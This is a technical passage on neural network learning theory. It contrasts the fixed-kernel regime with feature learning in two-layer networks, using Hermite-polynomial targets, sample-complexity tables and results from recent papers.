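Changing the learning rate can take the same network out of the kernel regime. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 tanh-shaped hidden units on 2,000 noisy examples. The target was a softplus function of the input's component along one direction, plus a small multiple of the input's squared length. They compared the eigenvalues of the weight and kernel matrices before and after training, and used the test error of the fixed starting kernel as a benchmark.

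| Training method | Learning rate | Spectra after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting kernel | – | – | 0.319 |
| Gradient descent | 5 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Gradient descent on random batches | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Gradient descent on random batches | 22 | unchanged except for one large outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail of large eigenvalues | 0.211 |

The outlier's eigenvector aligned with the target, so the network had learned the relevant direction. The two runs whose spectra stayed the same performed slightly worse than the fixed kernel. Heavy tails did not guarantee a lower error, and the researchers found no causal link between the two.

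They also proved that the kernels hardly change early in training if gradient descent changes only the hidden weights. For any fixed number of steps at a learning rate of order 1, the change is at most a constant divided by n, where n is the number of examples and grows in proportion to the width and the input dimension. Over all of training, they could show only that the total change stays bounded. A bounded change preserves the bulk of the eigenvalues but allows a few outliers, and one appeared at the large learning rate. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover the ReLU.

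### A target that depends on one direction

The gap between the two regimes is easiest to calculate for a target that depends on the input only through one unknown direction. Let the input x have d = 100 independent standard Gaussian entries, let u be a unit vector, and write z = u·x. The target is (h₁(z) + h₄(z))/√2, where h₁(z) = z and h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24 are Hermite polynomials scaled to a mean square of 1. About a hundred numbers specify this target, whereas a general polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients.

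A fixed kernel that depends only on lengths and angles cannot use the difference. It gives h₄ the same eigenvalue along u as along any other direction, so learning the quartic part takes on the order of d⁴ examples, as for a general quartic. Training is also slow, as the time constants for the sphere in 100 dimensions showed.

Now let the hidden weights turn. Berthier and colleagues use hidden weight vectors of length 1 and the mean-field scaling. They show that for a wide network in high dimension, training depends only on each unit's output weight a and its overlap s = w·u, the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and u. Let φₖ and σₖ be the k-th Hermite coefficients of the target and of the activation function. The degree-k part of the network's output is σₖ times the average of a·sᵏ over the units, so the error that remains in degree k is

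Rₖ = φₖ − σₖ · average(a sᵏ).

The overlap of each unit changes at the rate

ds/dt = a(1 − s²) Σₖ k σₖ s^(k−1) Rₖ.

At the start, a random direction in 100 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.1. The factor k s^(k−1) is then 1 for the linear part of the target and 0.004 for the quartic part, so nearly all the turning of the hidden weights comes from the linear part. Once the overlap reaches 0.9, the factor for the quartic part is 2.9, and the network can fit this part quickly. In the kernel regime the overlaps stay near 0.1, so s⁴ stays around 10⁻⁴. The quartic part of the output is proportional to a·s⁴, which is why its eigenvalue is so small.

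The learning order therefore depends on the target as well as the starting kernel. If we remove the target's linear part, the kernel's eigenvalue for h₄ stays the same, but gradient descent barely pushes the hidden weights towards u, and the network takes far longer to find that direction.

### How many examples the direction needs

A single gradient step shows why so few examples are enough. When the network's output starts near zero, the step moves each wᵣ along the average of y·x over the examples on which unit r is on, multiplied by the unit's output weight.

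1. The expected value of this average points along u and has length φ₁/2, which is 0.354 for our target. The quartic part contributes almost nothing.
2. The sampling noise is spread over all d directions. Its total length is about √(d/(2n)) for n examples, because half the inputs switch the unit on and the target has a mean square of 1.
3. With n = 1,000 the noise has length 0.224, and the cosine between the step and u is 0.85. With n = 10,000 the cosine is 0.98.

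A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to determine the direction. If the step is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, most hidden units respond mainly to z. With bias terms, the units switch on at different values of z, and fitting the rest of the target is nearly a one-dimensional problem.

*Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the earlier results for general targets of this kind. A fixed kernel needs on the order of dᵖ examples, where p is the degree of the polynomial. For gradient descent on the hidden weights, on the order of dᵏ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the information exponent, the lowest degree above 0 that appears in the target's Hermite expansion. The table compares three quartic targets for d = 100, leaving out constant factors.

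| Target | Information exponent | Fixed kernel | Gradient descent on hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁(z) + h₄(z) | 1 | 10⁸ | 100 |
| z⁴, which contains h₂ and h₄ | 2 | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

For the pure h₄, these rates give feature learning no advantage, but the number in the last column is not a lower limit. If gradient descent reuses examples, the hidden weights depend on each example's label after the first step. The next gradient then depends on the squares of the labels as well as the labels themselves, and the square of h₄ has an h₂ component. The relevant number in this case is the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can give.

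*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained layer by layer learns a typical polynomial of one or a few directions from order d examples in order d² time. The theorem excludes targets with some directions that the network can learn only after it has learned others. Other targets remain harder to learn. In simulations in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), a network with 15 hidden units needed about d² examples when the generative exponent was 4.

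### Stages of learning without a fixed kernel

Plateaus and stages also appear outside the kernel regime. Berthier and colleagues study networks whose output weights learn faster than the hidden weights by a factor 1/ε, with ε small. They propose that such a network learns the Hermite components of the target one degree after another. The constant takes time of order ε, the linear part takes order √ε log(1/ε), and each degree k ≥ 2 takes order ε^(1/(2k)). For ε = 10⁻⁸, these times are, up to constant factors, 10⁻⁸ for the constant, 0.002 for degree 1, 0.01 for degree 2 and 0.1 for degree 4.

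The network learns the degrees in an order similar to the kernel's, but the learning times do not depend on the input dimension d. In this example, degree 4 takes about 10 times as long as degree 2, compared with more than 5,000 times as long in the kernel regime with 100 inputs. Berthier and colleagues also found that the proposed order fails if the target has no component in the lowest degrees. If σₖ is zero, as it is for the ReLU at odd k from 3 on, the network never learns degree k.

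Much of the proposal rested on non-rigorous calculations. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) proved the learning times for the constant and linear parts, including the constant factor for the linear part. The proof assumes that every Hermite coefficient of the activation function and the target is positive, which rules out the ReLU. By the time the network has learned the linear part, the output weights have grown to order ε^(−1/4), while the overlaps are only of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 10⁻⁸, the output weights are around 100 and the overlaps around 0.01, so the hidden weights barely turn while the network fits the linear part.

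Gerbelot and Mourrat also corrected the original calculation for the quadratic part, which had dropped the terms for components the network had already learned, even though these terms do not vanish. A small fraction of the units grows strongly to build the quadratic part, and the other units rearrange to preserve the constant and linear parts. In the kernel regime, the error in each mode shrinks independently of the others, so no such compensation occurs.

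### How one large step changes the ReLU kernel

Lobo and colleagues describe the effect of feature learning as a change in the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Their target is a bounded function g of the input along one direction u, with average zero and a nonzero linear part. The number of examples n, the number of hidden units m and the input dimension d are all large and of similar size. The hidden weights are initially Gaussian with variance 1/d and are updated by one gradient step with a learning rate η of order d^ζ, where 1/2 ≤ ζ < 1. Ridge regression on new examples then fits the output weights.

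Lobo and colleagues prove that after the step, the hidden weights behave like Gaussian weights with covariance (A·I + B·uuᵀ)/d, where I is the identity matrix and u is the target's direction. A is close to 1, and B sets the size of the spike, the extra variance along u. In high dimension, B is about μ₁⁴η²/(β²d), where μ₁ is the average slope of g and β = m/d. With d = 100, m = 100, μ₁ = 1 and η = d^(3/4) ≈ 32, B is about 10.

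Before the step, the top eigenfunction of the output weights' kernel for the ReLU is ‖x‖, and the next ones are the coordinates. The table gives the eigenvalues before and after the step for this example, with A = 1.

| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenfunction | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Linear function along u | 0.0025 | 0.0275 |
| Linear functions perpendicular to u | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

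The step raises the two affected eigenvalues by similar amounts, B/(2πd) and B/(4d), but the eigenvalue of the linear function along u starts much lower, so gradient descent now fits that function 11 times as fast. The top eigenfunction also becomes proportional to ‖x‖(1 + τY₂), where Y₂ is the quadratic harmonic aligned with u, scaled to a mean square of 1, and τ is about 0.06 here. The function that gradient descent fits first therefore depends slightly on the target's direction.

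According to another of their theorems, the overall decay of the eigenvalues stays the same up to constant factors, so feature learning mainly changes which functions have the large eigenvalues.

The theorems do not determine eigenvalues as small as those of the quartic functions, but we can estimate them roughly. Lobo and colleagues show that a spike in the weights has the same effect on the kernel as stretching the inputs along u. Karkada and colleagues found that when variances are unequal, the eigenvalue of a degree-k function along a direction scales as the kth power of the variance in that direction. The variance along u rises from 1 to 11, so the eigenvalue of h₄(z) grows by a factor of about 11⁴, or more than 10,000. In 100 dimensions, gradient descent then learns the quartic part of the target about as fast as an ordinary quadratic function of the other coordinates. There are about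 5,000 such quadratic functions, compared with millions of quartic ones, so the number of examples needed to learn the quartic part falls by roughly the ratio of these counts.

Lobo and colleagues compared the starting kernel, the spiked kernel and a two-layer ReLU network with 400 hidden units in 300 dimensions. The target function, 2t² + 3t + 4 sin 2t along one direction, is unbounded, so the theorems don't cover it. As the number of examples grew, the network's test error approached that of the spiked kernel. The comparison favours the spiked kernel because it was given the direction u, while the network had to find it from the data.

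In real data, the target often depends on a direction in which the inputs vary strongly. Ba and colleagues model this by giving the inputs a variance of 1 + θ along u, and they let n grow only in proportion to d. A fixed kernel learns a polynomial of degree p only if θ is at least of order d^(1−1/p). A ReLU network with bias terms needs only one gradient step on the hidden weights if θ grows faster than d^(1−1/k), where k is the information exponent. For z⁴ in 10,000 dimensions, the threshold is about 1,000 for the kernel and 100 for the network.

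### Polynomials without a preferred direction

If the target is a general polynomial that doesn't depend on only a few directions, moving the hidden weights cannot make the number of examples needed grow more slowly with d. Any method needs about as many examples as the polynomial has coefficients, on the order of d^k₀ for degree k₀. Recent results for such targets instead improve how that number depends on the accuracy. An earlier theorem required d^k₀/ε² examples to reach a squared error of ε, as long as 1/ε² exceeds log d.

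Yang (2025), in *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning*, reduces this to d^k₀/ε, or 100 times fewer examples for ε = 0.01. No method can improve on this rate. The network is unusual because each hidden unit applies an adjustable sum of Legendre polynomials, one per degree, to the inner product of the input with a random vector. One gradient step on both layers selects the degrees to keep, and gradient descent then trains only the output weights. The random vectors never move, so "feature learning" here means finding the right degree. This matters because keeping degree 3 when the target has degree 2 would multiply the number of examples needed by d.

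In *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, Yang and Li (2026) obtain nearly the same rate with a ReLU network. They add a trainable combination of the units' starting on/off patterns to the output. The kernel of this addition is (π − θ)/(2π), the same as that of the bias terms on the circle, and it restores the odd degrees. Each training step projects the update onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, one for each harmonic up to degree k₀, so the noise in the remaining modes never enters the network. The remaining error is proportional to the number of fitted modes divided by n, as in the early-stopping calculation. If the degree is unknown, a separate procedure estimates it.

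This guarantee holds only when n is at least of order d^(2k₀), which is about 100 million examples for a quadratic target in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. Yang and Li say the result goes beyond the kernel regime because the projection adapts to the target's degree. But the learned function still lies in the span of the starting kernel's leading eigenfunctions, so the gain comes only from choosing among these functions.

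### From random features to full training

Training only some of the hidden weights may be enough. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* considers two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains all the output weights but only a proportion P of the hidden units, leaving the rest at their random starting values. P = 0 gives the random-feature network, and P = 1 gives the fully trained one.

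The paper bounds the squared error of the best such network with m hidden units. Up to constant factors and a logarithm, the bound is

(κ/m)^α, where 1/κ = P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀.

The constants κ₀ and κ₁ measure how poorly the fixed and the trainable units match the class of targets. For ReLU units with bias terms on the sphere in d dimensions, α = (d + 2)/(d − 1), κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 4√2 τ(d + 1)/d, where τ ≥ 1 is the scale of the random starting weights. The match is best at τ = 1.

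For d = 5 and τ = 10, κ₀ is 68 and full training reduces the bound by a factor of about 1,600. Training 4.1% of the hidden units achieves 90% of this reduction. For τ = 1, κ₀ is 6.8 and full training reduces the bound by a factor of about 28, but achieving 90% of this reduction requires training 38% of the units. Training a few units therefore helps most when the random ones are poorly placed.

The power of m is the same for every P, so in this bound training improves only the constant. This is because the bound covers all functions of limited norm in the kernel's own function space, including the hardest ones, and these functions do not share a direction that the hidden weights could find. The proof also draws the trainable units from a well-chosen distribution instead of running gradient descent, so the result concerns what the network can represent, not how long training takes.

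In the paper's experiments, training losses followed a similar curve in most configurations with up to 15 layers, falling quickly at small P and little afterwards. With the same number of trainable units, adding fixed random units also lowered the loss.

### What survives of the kernel's order

The kernel account often still describes early training. The first gradient step uses the starting weights, so the parts of the target that the starting kernel fits quickly also determine which way the hidden weights turn. In the one-direction example, the starting kernel fits the linear part of the target quickly, and the same part is the first to pull the units towards u. In Kalvankar's narrow networks on the circle, the kernel changed in a way that favoured low frequencies even more. Measured training times on the circle also followed the kernel's prediction in networks far narrower than the theorems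 require.

Karkada and colleagues checked that their three-layer networks were learning features, so their experiments test both accounts on one task. The starting kernel's eigenvalues predicted the order in which the networks learned Hermite polynomials, but not the 1/√λ growth of the training time.

A model with two weights shows how a fitting time of about 1/√λ can arise. Its output is √λ·ab, its target is 1, and the weights a and b start small. At first, each weight grows at a rate of √λ times the other, so both grow exponentially and the fit takes a time of about 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor. In a wide network in the kernel regime, the outputs of many such pairs add up to fit the target, so each pair stays close to its starting size and the error shrinks at a rate proportional to λ. The model is only a rough guide for polynomials of higher degree, because the output then depends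 on higher powers of the hidden weights.

The design of these experiments favours the kernel account because the polynomials were functions of the data's principal directions, which the kernel already distinguishes by their variance. When inputs are spread evenly, the kernel cannot distinguish one direction from another, and a target that depends on a single direction gains the most from feature learning. Each target was also a single polynomial, so the runs could not show whether learning a low-degree part speeds up learning a high-degree one.
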